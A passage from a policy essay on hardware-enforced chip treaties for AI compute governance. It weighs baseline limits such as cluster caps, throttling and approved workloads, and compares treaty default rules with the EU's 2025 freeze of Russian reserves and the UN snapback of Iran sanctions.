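A cap on cluster size shows how a sensible level can go out of date. Scher and colleagues set the cap at 16 H100-equivalents and calculate that such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes large training runs impractical. In one year it could do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate they cite, then after four years a one-year run on the same cluster could match what would have taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. That is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

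Small clusters may not stay separate. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. A baseline that limits the connection between clusters assumes that large training runs need fast links, which is becoming less true.

Slowing the chips by a flat percentage instead is harsh on states with few chips and may barely restrain those with the most. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which chips drop to 1 per cent of their performance when the licence expires. A state with 20,000 chips would be left with the equivalent of 200, which is close to a shutdown. A state with a million would have the equivalent of 10,000, and if the slowed chips could still work together efficiently, it could complete a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

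Approved workloads avoid these calculations, but an approval can't be withdrawn, and people may not understand how dangerous a model is until long after its release. Petrie and colleagues warn that letting each state approve workloads for its own chips could undermine the common policy, so approvals would need a quorum too.

Flaws in a baseline may be impossible to repair because the baseline protects anyone only if a quorum can't replace it without the owner's consent. Otherwise, a hostile quorum could remove it. The parties must therefore store it where no policy can overwrite it. If someone later finds a bug that lets a chip under the baseline run forbidden training, the parties can publish a repair, but an owner who wants to use the bug won't install it and can deliberately let the current policy expire so that the chip falls back to the baseline. The parties could allow repairs that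 all of them had signed, but a state that benefited from the bug would refuse to sign.

Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of FlexHEG, so the first treaty chips would probably have to rely on extensions. Once a baseline is practical, it should start strict, because the parties can loosen it later but can't tighten it. But a strict baseline would make a refusal more harmful in the early years, when the parties have had the least practice at reaching agreement.

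### Two diplomatic defaults

Diplomats already use default rules that take effect when the parties cannot agree, and two cases from late 2025 show how much the default can matter.

The EU froze the reserves of Russia's central bank in 2022. According to the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, all 27 member states had to agree every six months to extend the freeze. In the terms used above, *n* and *e* were both 27, so a single refusal would end the restriction. This gave great power to the government that cared least about it. By December 2025 there had been a threat to vote against renewal, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine*.

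On 12 December the EU changed the default so that governments wanting to end the freeze early must persuade others to act, whereas before, one government could end it by doing nothing. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of the reserves and has no six-monthly deadline. It rests on Article 122 of an EU treaty, which covers economic emergencies and needs only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The prohibition continues until Russia ends the war, provides reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the reserves would stay frozen even if the ordinary sanctions lapsed.

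The EU could work around a member's refusal because its treaties contained a second route that didn't need unanimity. A chip has only the routes its designers built in. If the design let three of five parties sign an emergency extension, every party would know this from the start and would bargain over it before joining. If it didn't, lawyers couldn't find such a power in the week before the policy expired. SIEPS also warns that countries strongly opposed to the EU's workaround might block later decisions that do require unanimity. A party bypassed on a chip policy extension could likewise block the next policy.

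The nuclear deal with Iran had the opposite default. Security Council resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015, lifted UN sanctions but included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" (UN News, 2025). The sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto continued relief, so an accuser with a veto could restore the sanctions alone. Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to prevent this, though they could have vetoed new sanctions.

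France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process in late August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief needed nine votes but got only four, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria (AP, 2025). A week later, China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, which failed by nine votes to four with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned the next evening.

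A chip treaty could not copy snapback directly, because an operator would never load a file containing an accusation against its own government. The parties would have to give chips short-lived permissions and decline to renew those of the accused state, which would require a separate renewal for each state's chips. When one renewal covers everyone, a party that refuses to sign stops its own chips too, unless it has found a way to run them without the renewal. With separate renewals, a group can shut down a rival's chips while its own keep running. Snapback sanctions similarly fell mainly on Iran and not on the governments that restored them. States that fear being singled out should probably insist on common renewals, even though these make it harder to punish a state that cheats.

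Both cases also allowed things that chips can't do. The Security Council was still voting on a compromise the day before the sanctions were due to return, and a successful vote would have taken effect at once. An extension signed on day 89 would arrive too late at a data centre ten days away by courier. The parties could soften this with a grace period. For example, chips could run finished models for two weeks after expiry but not train new ones. This would give hospitals two more weeks, while anyone planning a large training run would still face the original deadline.

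Governments can also dispute whether a default has taken effect. Before the vote on 19 September, Russia's representative argued that there were no legal or procedural grounds for snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A state that believes this can decline to enforce the sanctions. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear, a Belgian financial institution, in a dispute over the frozen reserves. The owner of a stopped chip has no equivalent recourse, because even if a court ruled that a government was wrong to withhold its signature, the chip would stay off until someone produced a valid file.

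Vague wording helped make both arrangements possible. Resolution 2231 refers to "significant" non-performance, and the test in the EU regulation is whether Russia's actions have "objectively ceased" to pose a serious risk. Governments can agree to such phrases while privately disagreeing about what they mean, and may never have to settle the disagreement. A chip treaty could be equally vague about when parties ought to sign an extension, since the chips only count signatures. But the Iran deal lasted ten years before the Council had to vote on snapback, while a three-month lifetime would force the parties to take a position four times a year.
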